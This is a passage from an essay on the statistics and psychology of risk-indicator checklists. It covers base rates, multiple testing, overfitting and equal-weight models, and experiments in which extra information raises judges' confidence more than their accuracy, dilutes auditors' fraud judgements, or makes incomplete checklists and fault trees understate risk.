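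Clemmow, Schumann and colleagues (2020), in *The Base Rate Study*, set out to measure how common risk indicators are in the general population. They took the indicators from a dataset of 125 lone-actor terrorists who planned attacks in the United States, Europe or Australia between 1990 and 2015, turned them into a questionnaire, and gave it to 2,108 members of the public in Britain, the United States and Western Europe.

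Some indicators did separate the groups. The terrorists more often had criminal convictions, a history of substance abuse or a diagnosed mental disorder, and were more often unemployed. But the public more often reported money troubles, a death in the family, problems in personal relationships and being disrespected. The public averaged 5.30 from a set of such recent stresses, and the terrorists averaged 3.23. Someone who had read only the terrorists' files could easily have taken these stresses for warning signs.

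Clemmow and colleagues acknowledge, though, that the two groups' data were collected differently. The public answered questions about themselves, while the terrorists' data came from court records, news reports and similar sources. Journalists rarely mention that an attacker once had a promise broken, and an item that nobody mentioned could be recorded as absent. So the study doesn't establish that terrorists have easier lives than other people, but it does show that these stresses are far too common to identify anyone as a terrorist.

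About 19.6% of the members of the public surveyed said they had engaged with an extremist group's propaganda. Even without the terrorists' data, this limits the indicator's likelihood ratio to 100 divided by 19.6, or about 5, which it would reach only if every future attacker also engaged with such propaganda. In a hypothetical population of 10 million adults with 100 future attackers, nearly 2 million people would show this sign, or about 19,600 for each attacker.

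Such figures are hard to get because people may not answer honestly. Clemmow and colleagues also tried an indirect method, in which people see a list of statements and report only how many apply to them. Half of them get one extra, sensitive statement, and the difference between the two groups' averages should be the share of people to whom it applies. For contact with extremists online, the method gave an impossible estimate of −40%, so the researchers used direct questions instead.

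They also warn against removing an indicator from the list just because it is common. A relationship breakdown may be the tipping point for someone who already has a grievance, a weapon and violent friends. This is reasonable, but testing a combination of indicators also requires a comparison group, and it takes far more data to find enough people with every indicator in the combination.

### Testing a hundred candidates

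A researcher with a comparison group can still end up with a bad list by testing too many candidates. The usual test calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. Researchers call the difference statistically significant if that probability is below 5%, so about 5% of useless indicators pass. Someone who tests 100 useless candidates should expect about five to appear predictive, and the chance that at least one will is over 99% if the tests are independent. Researchers will probably also find a plausible story for each, because people readily see meaning in coincidences.

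One remedy is a stricter test. When Clemmow and colleagues tested 25 sensitive items together, they lowered the threshold from 5% to 0.2%, which is 5% divided by 25. This makes weak but real indicators easier to miss. Another remedy is to take the indicators that passed and test them on new cases. Of five useless indicators that passed the first time, an average of only 0.25 will pass again at the 5% threshold.

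The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), for example, had officers watch airport passengers for signs of stress, fear and deception, give points for each, and pull aside anyone who scored above a threshold. *Aviation Security* (2013), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, states that the agency trained officers to spot 94 signs. An official validation study tested 41 indicators against four outcomes: fraudulent documents, serious prohibited or illegal items, arrest, and any combination of these. Of the 164 possible comparisons, about eight would pass a 5% test by chance, four of them in the expected direction.

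The study reported that 14 indicators had a significant positive relation to at least one outcome. When GAO reran the analysis on the full data, it found 18, but it also found 20 with a significant negative relation, meaning passengers who showed the sign were less likely to, for example, be carrying something illegal. Chance alone should produce fewer than 18 positive results, but the data covered nearly 250,000 referrals. In a sample that large even a tiny difference is significant, so significance is a poor measure of how diagnostic an indicator is.

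GAO considered the data too unreliable to settle the matter. The data also covered only passengers whom officers had already pulled aside, and that selection alone can distort the results. A passenger who lacked one sign must usually have had others to reach the threshold, so even a useful sign can look useless or even negatively related to the outcome.

### Too few harmful cases to learn from

A related problem is overfitting, in which a model built from many indicators fits accidents of the cases used to build it as well as real patterns. If there are ten past disasters and 1,000 irrelevant features, each present in half of all cases, the chance that a given feature was present in all ten disasters is 1 in 1,024, so we would expect about one of the 1,000 to have been. A model that relies on that feature will fit all ten past disasters, but the feature has only a 50% chance of being present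 in the next one.

A common safeguard is to require a minimum number of events per variable, which is the number of harmful cases divided by the number of candidate indicators. Kozhevnikova, Yukhnenko and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning for violence prediction*, use a minimum of 10 for regression, which fits one weight per indicator, and 20 for more flexible methods. *Limited generalizability and high risk of bias in multivariable models*, a review of dementia prediction models, notes that the exact number is still disputed. Any of these minimums is hard to reach when the harm is rare. With a 1% base rate and 20 indicators, 20 events per variable requires 400 harmful cases, and so records on about 40,000 people.

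Kozhevnikova and colleagues reviewed 40 violence-prediction models, all built with flexible methods. Only six had more than 20 events per variable. Five had between 10 and 20, 20 had fewer than 10, and the reviewers could not work out the figure for the other nine. One model used 67 variables to predict 26 violent outcomes, or 0.4 events per variable. Its reported AUC (area under the curve) was 0.91, meaning it had a 91% chance of scoring a randomly chosen violent person higher than a randomly chosen non-violent one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. With so few events per variable, that score could come largely from overfitting, and the review lists no test of the model on outside data.

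Only three of the 38 studies in the review ran such a test. A model of violent reoffending within six months had 43 events per variable, yet its AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.69 when its developers tried it in a different place. Another model had only 2.6 events per variable and fell less, from 0.98 to 0.91. A handful of models can't establish a pattern, but the first result shows that having plenty of events isn't enough. It reduces the risk of chance findings in a small sample, but it doesn't help when an indicator is less strongly related to violence in one place than in another.

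Kozhevnikova and colleagues argue that flexible methods are unlikely to beat simpler regression on ordinary case records, as one of the studies they reviewed found for sexual reoffending. They would reserve flexible methods for large datasets with complicated structure.

### Adding up instead of fitting weights

Dawes went further and asked whether anyone needs to fit weights at all. His alternative is to have experts choose the indicators and say which direction each one points in, put them all on a common scale, and add them up with equal weights. He compared this with human judges and with regression weights fitted on some cases and tested on others. These are the correlations with the actual outcomes for three of his examples:

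| Prediction | Average judge | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis, from a personality test | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' grades at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of students at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights predicted better than the judges every time, though the judges' figure for Oregon rests on only 23 students. Equal weights also predicted better than the fitted weights twice, with the diagnosis data as the exception. This fits Dawes's report that fitted weights need about 15 to 20 cases per indicator before they do better than equal ones. The diagnosis data had 861 patients and 11 test scores, or 78 patients per score, whereas the Illinois data had 90 students and 10 indicators, or 9 students per indicator.

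Equal weights do well partly because the exact weights matter less than people expect. If X and Y are uncorrelated indicators on the same scale, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.8. Hogarth (2006), in *On ignoring scientific evidence*, adds that equal weights lose no accuracy to overfitting because they aren't estimated from past cases. In the error formula behind Gigerenzer's simple rules, equal weights add some bias but reduce variance.

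Equal weights still depend on a well-chosen list. Dawes repeats his earlier conclusion that one only needs to pick the right variables and be able to add. The average of the five uncorrelated indicators had a correlation of 0.45 with the outcome. Adding 15 indicators unrelated to the outcome halves that correlation to 0.22, whereas adding 15 more like the first five would raise it to 0.89. A regression with enough data would learn to give the useless indicators almost no weight, but an equal-weight sum counts them as much as the good ones.

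More indicators help when each adds information the others lack and there are good grounds for saying whether it signals higher or lower risk. According to Hogarth, how well a simple rule does depends partly on the amount of data, the redundancy among cues and the amount of error in the environment.

An equal-weight sum also provides only a ranking of cases. That is enough for choosing the best ten applicants, which is close to the problem Dawes had in mind, but a child protection worker can't tell from a ranking whether a family's risk is 3% or 30%.

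According to Dawes's results, experts are important for choosing and assessing indicators. In a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn, which Dawes and Hogarth both describe, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer. They rated specific features of each slide and then the overall severity. The overall ratings did not predict how long patients lived, but a statistical model that combined the doctors' own ratings of the features did. The doctors knew which features to look for and could recognize them, but they were bad at combining them into an overall judgment.

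### Choosing before looking

On the 20-item list, an expert who names one indicator in advance and then finds it has evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3. An expert who reads the file first and then picks out whichever indicator is present has evidence with a ratio of about 1.1, because 88% of harmless files contain at least one indicator on the list. The ratios differ even if both experts cite the same indicator in the same file, because the second expert would have accepted other indicators too. Nobody can work out how many unless she says how she searched.

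The main statistical case for choosing indicators in advance is that it limits the expert's freedom to pick evidence after examining the case. If she also fixes the threshold, the outcome and the deadline, other people can count her false alarms and misses. A 2008 study for the US Department of Defense, which GAO cites, criticised behaviour detection because screeners decided after the fact that guilt had caused someone's odd behaviour, without having set criteria beforehand. Dawes recommends that clinicians record their predictions as they make them, so that failures are as easy to recall as successes.

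Dawes's own article shows how easily the problem arises. He describes a study in which loan officers used five financial ratios to judge which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt. They averaged 74% correct, and Dawes notes that a single ratio, assets to liabilities, gets 80%. The ratio is sensible, but he singled it out after the study was over. With several ratios and many possible cut-offs to choose from, one of them was likely to look good, so the 80% needs checking on other firms.

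Choosing an indicator in advance doesn't make it valid. TSA's officers had a fixed list with fixed points, yet police arrested only 365 of about 61,000 passengers referred at 49 airports over two years. The database had no category for terrorism among its reasons for arrest. TSA later revised and shortened the list. In 2017 GAO reviewed all 178 sources offered in support of the revised list and found no valid evidence for 28 of its 36 indicators, according to CAPA's *TSA does not have valid evidence supporting most revised behavioural indicators* (2017). But having a fixed list did allow the auditors to check specific indicators.

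The argument against choosing indicators in advance is that a fixed list goes out of date as the world changes. An opinion piece on cyber intelligence in HSToday, a homeland security publication, argues that analysts shouldn't call a suspicious activity an indicator until they have tested it against similar past events. It also warns that an indicator that passed such a test may no longer work, and that analysts under deadline pressure use it anyway. Attackers who learn which indicators are on a list can avoid them. A fixed list also omits signs that nobody thought of, and it may separately affect the user's attention.

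These objections apply to a list that never changes, which advance selection doesn't require. Statistically, the indicators have to be chosen before they are tested, but some data can be examined first. A machine-learning developer can use data to choose the indicators, as long as the model is judged on cases that weren't used to choose them. An analyst who notices something new can investigate it at once and add it to the list for future cases, but she can't count the case that suggested it as evidence that it works.

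Each revision does have a drawback, because the new list starts with no record. An agency that assesses 1,000 cases a year, with a base rate of 1%, sees about ten harmful ones. If it rewrites its list every January, it can judge each version only on that year's ten or so harmful cases.

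## Experiments on giving judges more indicators

Extra indicators should improve a prediction if each one adds information and the reader combines them well. To study how people use them, psychologists have shown people a case, asked for a judgement, then added information and asked again. People usually become more confident, but their accuracy often barely changes and sometimes falls.

### Confidence rises faster than accuracy

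In *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments*, Stuart Oskamp (1965) gave 32 judges, eight of them clinical psychologists, the case file of a fairly ordinary man in four parts, each covering a later period of his life. After each part, the judges answered 25 multiple-choice questions about his personality and said how confident they were. Guessing would have got 20% right. The judges got 26% right after the first part and 28% after the last, while their average confidence rose from 33% to 53%.

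The best-known experiment of this type tested eight skilled horse-racing handicappers, who predict races from the horses' records. Slovic described it in *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy* (1973), a talk to finance researchers. Each handicapper looked through 88 variables, such as the weight a horse would carry and the jockey's record, and picked the 5, 10, 20 and 40 he most wanted. They then forecast 40 past races, disguised so that nobody could recognise them, according to the Center for the Study of Intelligence's *Do You Really Need More Information?* (1999), a CIA publication. Each handicapper forecast every race four times, with more of his chosen variables each time.

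*Additional information*, an online chapter on decision making, reports that with five variables, the handicappers named the winner 17% of the time and expected to be right 19% of the time. Each race had ten horses, so guessing would have been right 10% of the time. Accuracy was still 17% with ten variables and with all 40, and about the same with 20. Confidence rose with each increase, to 24% with ten variables and over 30% with all 40.

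The eight handicappers did not all follow these averages. As they got more information, three became less accurate, two more accurate, and three stayed about the same. But a handicapper who is right 17% of the time picks only about seven winners in 40 races, so luck in one or two races could have decided which group he fell into. Eight handicappers are also too few to show how common each pattern is. The evidence that confidence rose is firmer, because it rose in all eight.

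Each man picked his favourite variables first, and racing statistics overlap a lot, so the later ones may have added little information. The mistake was to expect the extra variables to help so much, since flat accuracy is not a bias in itself.

Tsai, Klayman and Hastie (2008), in *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence*, found a smaller gap. In one of their three studies, people who knew a lot about American college football predicted games from statistics about two unnamed teams. They started with six measures of each team's performance and got six more at a time, up to 30. The psychologist Art Markman, writing on The Health Care Blog, reports that accuracy rose from 63% to 67% and confidence from about 68% to 79%. The extra statistics may have helped a little, but overconfidence grew from about 5 percentage points to 12. Tsai and colleagues suggest that people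 don't allow for their limited ability to use the additional information.

In all these experiments, each person judged the same case repeatedly, with more information each time. Some of the added confidence could therefore have come from spending longer on the case or from having already committed to an answer.

*The illusion of knowledge* (Hall, Ariss and Todorov, 2007) avoided this problem by giving different people different amounts of information. All participants predicted professional basketball games from the teams' win records and the halftime score, but only half were told the teams' names. Basketball fans who knew the names were more confident and believed that the names helped. But knowing the names made participants less accurate, because they relied less on the statistics and tended to bet on familiar teams against the odds.

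Familiarity can be a useful indicator. In *Effects of ignorance and information on judgments and decisions*, Ayton, Onkal and McReynolds (2011) had Turkish and English students forecast English football matches. The Turkish students knew very little about English football and picked teams whose name or city they had heard of, yet they did about as well as the English students. Well-known clubs may often be stronger, so people with no better information can use fame to predict results. The fans in Hall's study had better information, the halftime score, but still let fame influence their predictions.

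### Why the extra indicators go to waste

One reason is that people use fewer indicators than they think. In an experiment described by the Center for the Study of Intelligence, stock market analysts predicted the growth of 50 securities from figures such as dividend yield, then said how much weight they had given each figure. Researchers compared these accounts with statistical models fitted to the analysts' predictions. In this and similar studies, the models were more accurate than the experts' own accounts of their judgements. Experts overestimated the influence of minor factors and underestimated their reliance on a few major ones. An expert given 40 variables may believe that she weighed them all when most had almost no effect on her answer.

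Another reason is inconsistency. Slovic had his handicappers judge races a second time with the same information, and their rankings often changed. They changed more when the handicappers had more variables, according to an excerpt of his talk posted by the blogger Big Al (2020) in *Study of Horse Handicappers*. A longer list gives a person more ways to justify a ranking, and they may focus on different variables on different days.

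Knowledge can make predictions worse by giving judges more indicators to use. *Intuitive Theories of Behavior* (Arkes and Kajdasz, 2011), a review for intelligence analysts, describes an experiment in which undergraduates and graduate students in finance predicted how companies' shares would perform. The graduate students did worse. They recognised far more potential predictors in the financial data and relied on different ones for different companies. The undergraduates had to use the few figures they understood, which made their predictions more consistent.

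A study of medical students provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion. The Center for the Study of Intelligence reports that students who said they aimed to collect information thoroughly, instead of forming and testing hypotheses, made less accurate diagnoses than average. But nobody assigned the students to these strategies, and weaker students may collect more information because they don't know what is wrong with the patient.

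### The illusion of validity

To explain why extra indicators raise confidence even when they add little, Kahneman and Tversky proposed that people feel confident when a prediction fits the evidence well, and that consistent evidence seems to fit better. For example, people predict that a student will average a B more confidently from two B grades than from an A and a C. They called this confidence the illusion of validity, because it often persists in people who know that their predictions are generally inaccurate.

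Indicators often agree because they overlap. Suppose an employer has two tests, each with a correlation of 0.4 with job performance. By Dawes's formula, the average of the two has a correlation of about 0.57 with performance if the tests are uncorrelated with each other, but only 0.42, hardly better than one test, if they have a correlation of 0.8 with each other. Yet most applicants will get similar scores on the overlapping tests, and that consistency will make the employer feel sure about them. With the uncorrelated tests, many applicants will do well on one and badly on the other, which will make the employer hesitate even though the pair predicts performance much better.

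Kahneman and Tversky tested how correlation between scores affects confidence in several studies, keeping the validity of each score the same. Participants were consistently more confident when the scores were highly correlated, even though such scores gave them less information. An auditor who sees four risk indicators caused by the same boardroom quarrel may likewise be overconfident.

The illusion also affects how extreme people's predictions are. If an assessment has a correlation of r with the outcome, then the best predictions vary less than the outcomes do:

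spread of predictions = r × spread of outcomes

Officers on an Israeli army selection board knew from research that their assessments had a correlation of only about 0.2 to 0.4 with later results. The grades they predicted for officer training school should therefore have been spread 20% to 40% as widely as the actual grades. In over 200 cases, the officers predicted too few failures, but otherwise the predicted and actual grades had almost identical distributions, as they would if the assessments were perfect.

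### How irrelevant facts dilute a warning

So far, adding indicators has made people overconfident. It can also make their judgements less extreme. This is called the dilution effect when the added information has no bearing on the outcome.

In a 1981 experiment by Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley, 59 graduate students in social work read profiles of 12 clients and rated how likely each was to be a child abuser. Some profiles contained one or two facts that other people had considered strong evidence, such as that the client's stepfather had sexually assaulted him. The researchers added zero, two, four or eight facts that the same people had considered irrelevant, such as that he was born in Muskegon, Michigan. The irrelevant facts greatly reduced the effect of the strong evidence, according to Arkes and Kajdasz.

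The irrelevant facts should have had no effect, because their likelihood ratio is 1. The students seem to have done something closer to averaging. Suppose a student scores a damning fact 9 out of 10 and each neutral fact 5, and averages the scores. The damning fact alone gives 9. With two neutral facts the average is 6.3, and with eight it is 5.4, so the person being judged hardly stands out.

Irrelevant evidence dilutes auditors' judgements too. In a 1992 experiment, Karl Hackenbrack had auditors assess how much a company's exposure to fraudulent reporting had changed, and their judgements were less extreme when he mixed irrelevant evidence with relevant evidence. *Mitigating the Dilution Effect in Auditors’ Judgments Using a Frequency Response Mode* (Eilifsen, Kochetova and Messier, 2017) describes this and several later experiments. Hoffman and Patton found that auditors diluted their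 judgements whether or not they were held accountable. Glover also found that accountability made no difference, but that time pressure reduced the effect, perhaps because hurried auditors skip the less important facts. In Shelton's research, audit managers and partners were less susceptible to dilution than senior auditors, who rank below them.

Psychologists disagree about what causes dilution. One explanation is that people judge by similarity, and a man from Muskegon who works in a hardware store doesn't seem much like a child abuser. The other is that people mention only what is relevant in ordinary conversation, so participants may assume that the experimenter included the man's birthplace for a reason. If so, dilution is partly a product of the experiment. Eilifsen and colleagues prefer the similarity explanation for auditors, who sort relevant from irrelevant evidence every day. But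 a client's managers choose much of what an auditor hears, as an experimenter does for participants, and a dishonest manager can supply plenty of good news that is true but unrelated to the fraud.

Eilifsen and colleagues tested whether asking for a frequency instead of a probability would help people ignore irrelevant facts. They asked some participants for the probability of fraud and others how many companies in a group of similar ones would be fraudulent. People often handle base rates better as counts, and the researchers hoped the easier arithmetic would leave participants more attention for this task.

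Their first experiment had 108 graduate students of auditing, of whom 70 already worked as auditors. The base rate of fraud was 1%. Participants read about three signs of fraud, such as transactions with related parties outside the ordinary course of business, and estimated the risk. They then read three more facts, which were favourable, unfavourable or neutral but supposedly irrelevant to fraud, and estimated the risk again. Favourable facts cut the average estimate by 25 percentage points when people gave probabilities, but by only 8 when they gave frequencies. The format made no reliable difference for neutral or unfavourable facts.

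Part of the difficulty was deciding which facts were irrelevant. The seven audit managers who rated the material beforehand often disagreed, and so did the participants. Among the 63 participants who classified every fact as intended, the overall advantage of frequencies was no longer statistically significant on the main measure.

They therefore used more clearly irrelevant facts in a second experiment, with 110 participants, 82 of them practising auditors. The format had no significant overall effect, and the estimates hardly moved. Favourable facts raised the average estimate by 0.9 points when people gave probabilities and lowered it by 0.5 points when they gave frequencies. A rise after favourable facts isn't dilution, so the frequency format had no dilution to reduce, although Eilifsen and colleagues count this difference in its favour.

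The second result suggests that auditors can mostly ignore a fact when it is clearly irrelevant. But these auditors had written down an estimate before seeing the irrelevant facts, which may have made them reluctant to change it. Auditors who see relevant and irrelevant facts together in one file would have no earlier estimate to keep.

Dilution also doesn't always make a judgement worse. In the first experiment, applying Bayes' rule to the rates in the case gave a risk of just under 8%. Before reading any irrelevant facts, participants who answered in probabilities were off by an average of 54 percentage points, and those who answered in frequencies by 29. An estimate can't be more than 8 points too low, so nearly all of that error was overestimation. The benchmark came from an earlier version of the case without the three signs of fraud, so the right answer may be somewhat higher. When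 irrelevant good news lowered these estimates, it probably made them more accurate, even though it shouldn't have affected them.

### More certain of a weaker warning

Overconfidence and dilution sound like opposites. They can occur together because an estimate of risk is different from confidence in that estimate.

Suppose fraud has a base rate of 10% and an auditor finds a sign with a likelihood ratio of 9. The odds rise from 1:9 to 1:1, so the risk is 50%. She then reads 11 more items. Three are consequences of the same event as the first sign, and eight are ordinary facts about the company, unrelated to fraud. None of them adds information, so the risk is still 50%. But if the ordinary facts make the company seem less like a fraud, she may lower her estimate to 30% and, having read 12 items, be surer of it than she was of 50%. She is then less likely to investigate, because the risk seems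 lower, or to look for evidence that would change her mind.

When someone predicts which of two football teams will win, being 80% confident in one team is the same as giving it an 80% chance, so more information can't raise their confidence while lowering the probability they give. The effect probably depends on the kind of information. Statistics that seem relevant make people surer of their pick, while irrelevant facts about the teams might move them back towards 50%. An experiment could separate the two effects by asking auditors for a risk estimate and the range in which they think the true risk lies, first with a short file and then with a long one.

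### Information that does help

More information can reduce overconfidence. Peterson and Pitz (1986), in *Effects of amount of information on predictions of uncertain quantities*, asked some people for their best estimate of a quantity and others for a range with a 90% chance of containing the true value. The ranges were too narrow, as in earlier studies, so people were overconfident. But with more information, the ranges widened, the predictions became more accurate, and overconfidence fell.

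The way they asked the question may explain part of this. People who have to state a range must think about how far the quantity might vary, which is easier to see when the evidence conflicts, while people who only rate how sure they feel can ignore that variation. This fits the Center for the Study of Intelligence's caution that additional information can lower an analyst's confidence, particularly if it is contradictory. If this explanation is right, a long list of indicators does the most harm when they all agree.

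The kind of information also matters. The Center argues that analysts mostly receive more detail about variables they already consider, or facts about variables that have little influence on the outcome, and that neither improves accuracy much. They benefit more from correcting the value of a key variable or learning which variables matter.

Fischhoff and Slovic (1978), in *A Little Learning*, tested something close to the last of these. Participants studied a few examples and then judged new ones, for instance deciding whether a European or an American had written a sentence, or whether an ulcer was malignant. Half of them saw the right answers for the examples. Fischhoff and Slovic expected that these people would become more confident without becoming more accurate. These are the results for four of the tasks, with each person choosing between two answers:

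| Task | Correct, answers shown | Confidence, answers shown | Correct, no answers | Confidence, no answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting | 77.0% | 74.5% | 53.3% | 64.5% |
| Ulcers | 76.3% | 70.2% | 58.5% | 59.9% |
| Share prices | 49.3% | 64.3% | 44.0% | 67.1% |
| Horse races | 41.5% | 60.3% | 39.1% | 65.1% |

The researchers were wrong about handwriting and ulcers, where people learned a great deal from eight or ten examples and their confidence was about right or slightly too low. People did worse than chance on shares and horses, yet thought they were right more than 60% of the time.

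These people found out how the indicators related to outcomes, rather than getting more indicators for each case. That helped when there was a relation to learn, but when there wasn't, they hardly noticed. The ulcer cases were also artificial, and their valid signs pointed overwhelmingly to one diagnosis, which made them much easier to learn from than a typical patient.

### Real stakes and real feedback

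In a laboratory task, the experimenter can keep the case the same and change only the information. If judgements then change, the information probably caused it. But participants may not try very hard when they have nothing to lose, and they can't correct themselves if they never learn the result, so these tasks can't show how large the errors are among working professionals.

Carelessness is unlikely to be the main explanation. In one of Hall's experiments, basketball fans bet real money, and those who knew the team names earned less but still believed the names helped. Holding auditors accountable didn't remove dilution either.

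An expert's confidence may mean little even when the stakes are serious. Arkes and Kajdasz describe a 1993 study of 198 physicians who were about to insert a catheter into a patient's heart. The physicians estimated three measures of heart function and said how confident they were, and the catheter then gave the true values. Their confidence had essentially no relation to their accuracy. More experienced physicians were more confident but no more accurate.

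*A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making* (Miller, Spengler and Spengler, 2015) combined 36 studies of 1,485 clinicians and found a weak positive correlation of 0.15 between confidence and accuracy. Confidence therefore accounts for only about 2% of the variation in accuracy. The meta-analysis doesn't show how either changes when clinicians get more information.

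Arkes and Kajdasz think the physicians lacked a particular kind of feedback. The physicians saw the catheter's readings regularly, but had never had to write down a prediction first, so hindsight could hide their errors. Canadian intelligence analysts made specific forecasts about events in the Middle East and Africa and could compare them with what happened. They were much better calibrated than the professionals in psychologist Philip Tetlock's well-known study, whose stated confidence was off by about 15 percentage points. But the analysts had also thought about their questions for a long time, and colleagues and superiors reviewed their forecasts, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from feedback.

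## Experiments on checklists drawn up in advance

An organisation can give every expert the same list of indicators before anyone opens a case. This has a statistical advantage, because nobody can choose the evidence after seeing it. But a list also changes what its users notice. In some experiments, auditors with a list of warning signs rated a fraudulent company as less risky than auditors without a list.

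### Causes missing from a diagram

Engineers use a fault tree, a diagram that starts with a failure and branches into possible causes, to work out how a system could fail. In 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested whether people would notice large gaps in a fault tree for a car that won't start. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes the results.

One group of college students saw a full tree, with six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems". Two other groups saw trees with only three of the named branches, plus the one for other problems. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each branch caused. These are the average answers, as percentages:

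| Cause | Full tree (93 people) | First shortened tree (29) | Second shortened tree (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | not shown |
| Starting system | 19.5 | not shown | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | not shown |
| Ignition | 14.4 | not shown | 34.3 |
| Engine | 7.6 | 11.6 | not shown |
| Mischief | 5.1 | not shown | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |

Removing a branch from the tree doesn't stop cars from failing that way, so people who saw a shortened tree should have moved those failures to "all other problems". For the first shortened tree, the answer consistent with the full tree was 46.8%, the sum of the three missing branches (19.5%, 14.4% and 5.1%) and the 7.8% originally assigned to "all other problems". The average answer was 14.0%. For the second, the average answer was 22.7% and the consistent answer was 61.1%. In both cases, people assigned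 most of the missing share to the causes still shown.

In a follow-up study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought it was less common for cars to fail to start. So an incomplete list can lower someone's estimate of the overall risk and lead them to misjudge its causes.

Professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience did the same task. The 13 who saw the full tree put 6.0% of failures under "all other problems". The 16 who saw the first shortened tree put 21.5% there, when 44.1% would have been consistent. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the gaps as lay people. That is a little harsh, because the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "all other problems", compared with 16% for the students who saw the same tree. But the groups of mechanics were too small to show that experience made the difference.

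Slovic and colleagues' explanation is "out of sight, out of mind". People judge how common something is partly by how easily they can think of examples, and the diagram shows some causes but not others. Psychologists call the failure to allow for missing information "omission neglect".

People may also have trusted the diagram. The instructions described its branches as "major deficiencies", so a reader could reasonably assume that anything missing was minor. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, set out to test this explanation against two others. The missing causes may not come to mind, or the categories may be ambiguous, so that someone who sees no ignition branch might count a faulty ignition switch as a battery problem. If trust is the cause, warning people that the list is incomplete should help. But the instructions already said that the categories probably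 didn't cover everything, and people still greatly underestimated "all other problems".

The original paper, reprinted as *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012), also reports that a cause seemed more important when the diagram showed it as two branches instead of one. An audit form with six questions about pressure on managers and one about suppliers might therefore make pressure seem more important, even if the form's writer just found questions about pressure easier to think of.

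### Questionnaires about signs of fraud

In 1989, Pincus tested a questionnaire that directed auditors' attention to possible signs of fraud. Wood reports in *The impact of decision aid use on the dilution effect* that the questionnaire made no significant difference to auditors' ratings in a case without fraud. In a case with fraud, auditors who used the questionnaire rated the risk lower than those who did not.

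One fraud can't show that a low rating was wrong. But a useful tool should raise the ratings of fraudulent companies relative to honest ones, and this questionnaire did the opposite. With only one case of each kind, the result could depend on the cases chosen. For example, the questionnaire may have left out the signs that mattered in that fraud.

In *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools*, Asare and Wright (2004) gave 69 auditors a real case in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission had taken action over fraud. Auditors with a standard risk checklist rated the risk of fraud lower than auditors without one. The study included no honest company for comparison, so the checklist might have lowered ratings for any company. This result is therefore weaker evidence than Pincus's that checklists make auditors worse at telling fraudulent companies from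 honest ones.

Asare and Wright also had the auditors plan their audit, and gave some of them a standard programme, a ready-made list of procedures. The auditors given a programme planned less effective tests for fraud than those who worked without one, according to a benchmark that a panel of experts had validated. This finding doesn't depend on knowing the correct risk.

Auditors who rated the risk higher did not plan better tests, but they were more eager to consult fraud specialists. Correcting the ratings might therefore have improved the audit only by leading auditors to bring in a specialist.

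### When a mostly empty form should reassure

Most companies show few of the risk indicators on a long checklist. If an auditor answers "yes" to two questions and "no" to 18, should she be reassured?

On the invented 20-item list from earlier, each sign appears in 30% of harmful cases and 10% of harmless ones. An absent sign multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. The 18 absent signs outweigh the two that are present, so the risk falls from 1% to about 0.1%.

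But suppose that each sign is rarer, and appears in 5% of harmful cases and 1% of harmless ones. Each present sign now multiplies the odds by 5, while an absent one multiplies them by only 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96, because nearly all harmful cases lack it too. If the signs are independent within each group, then

odds after reading the form = (1/99) × 5² × 0.96¹⁸ ≈ 0.12

which is a risk of about 11%. The two forms look identical, but one should make the auditor much less worried and the other much more. If she counts every "no" as heavily as a "yes", she will be badly wrong about the second. Ordinary lists of fraud signs don't include the figures she would need to tell which kind she has.

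Pincus offered two guesses about why her questionnaire lowered ratings. Auditors who used it may have considered fewer relevant facts, or they may have considered a balanced mix of good, neutral and bad signs while those without it concentrated on the bad ones.

Wood proposes that a list of warning signs encourages auditors to judge by similarity, because it gives them a picture of a typical fraudulent company. Anything about the client that doesn't match, even its choice of paid holidays, then makes fraud seem less likely.

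To test this, Wood had 140 auditors, with an average of 38 months' experience, assess an invented publisher of college textbooks. Some had a list of red flags, and some saw irrelevant facts mixed in with the relevant ones. The irrelevant facts lowered the ratings given by auditors with the list more than those given by auditors without it. This result fits Wood's explanation and means that a list can worsen the dilution effect.

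### Last year's answers

Audit firms often give staff a form that already contains last year's answers. Bonner and Majors (2025), in *Mitigating Workpaper Default Effects that Impair Auditors' Risk Assessment Accuracy*, tested how this affects junior auditors, using 111 participants with an average of 14 months' experience. The auditors rated 19 risk factors at a company, 14 of which had changed since the previous year. All of them could consult the previous year's file, but only half received a form with that year's ratings already entered.

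Half of each group also received a short instruction. It said that the firm's leaders wanted them to concentrate on whether each risk had gone up, gone down or stayed the same, and explained why this mattered. These are the average numbers of correct ratings (for changed factors, a rating was correct if it moved in the right direction):

| Form | Changed factors, out of 14 | Unchanged factors, out of 5 |
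|---|---|---|
| Filled in | 7.39 | 4.57 |
| Blank | 9.82 | 3.14 |
| Filled in, with instruction | 9.26 | 4.48 |
| Blank, with instruction | 10.11 | 3.89 |

Without the instruction, auditors with filled-in forms missed more of the changes but did better on unchanged factors. The experiment had an unusually large share of changed factors. At the same success rates, the filled-in form would produce more correct ratings overall at any company where fewer than about 62% of the factors had changed. But leaving an old rating in place after the risk has risen is the more serious error, because it can lead to too little testing and a missed misstatement, while raising a rating unnecessarily mostly wastes time.

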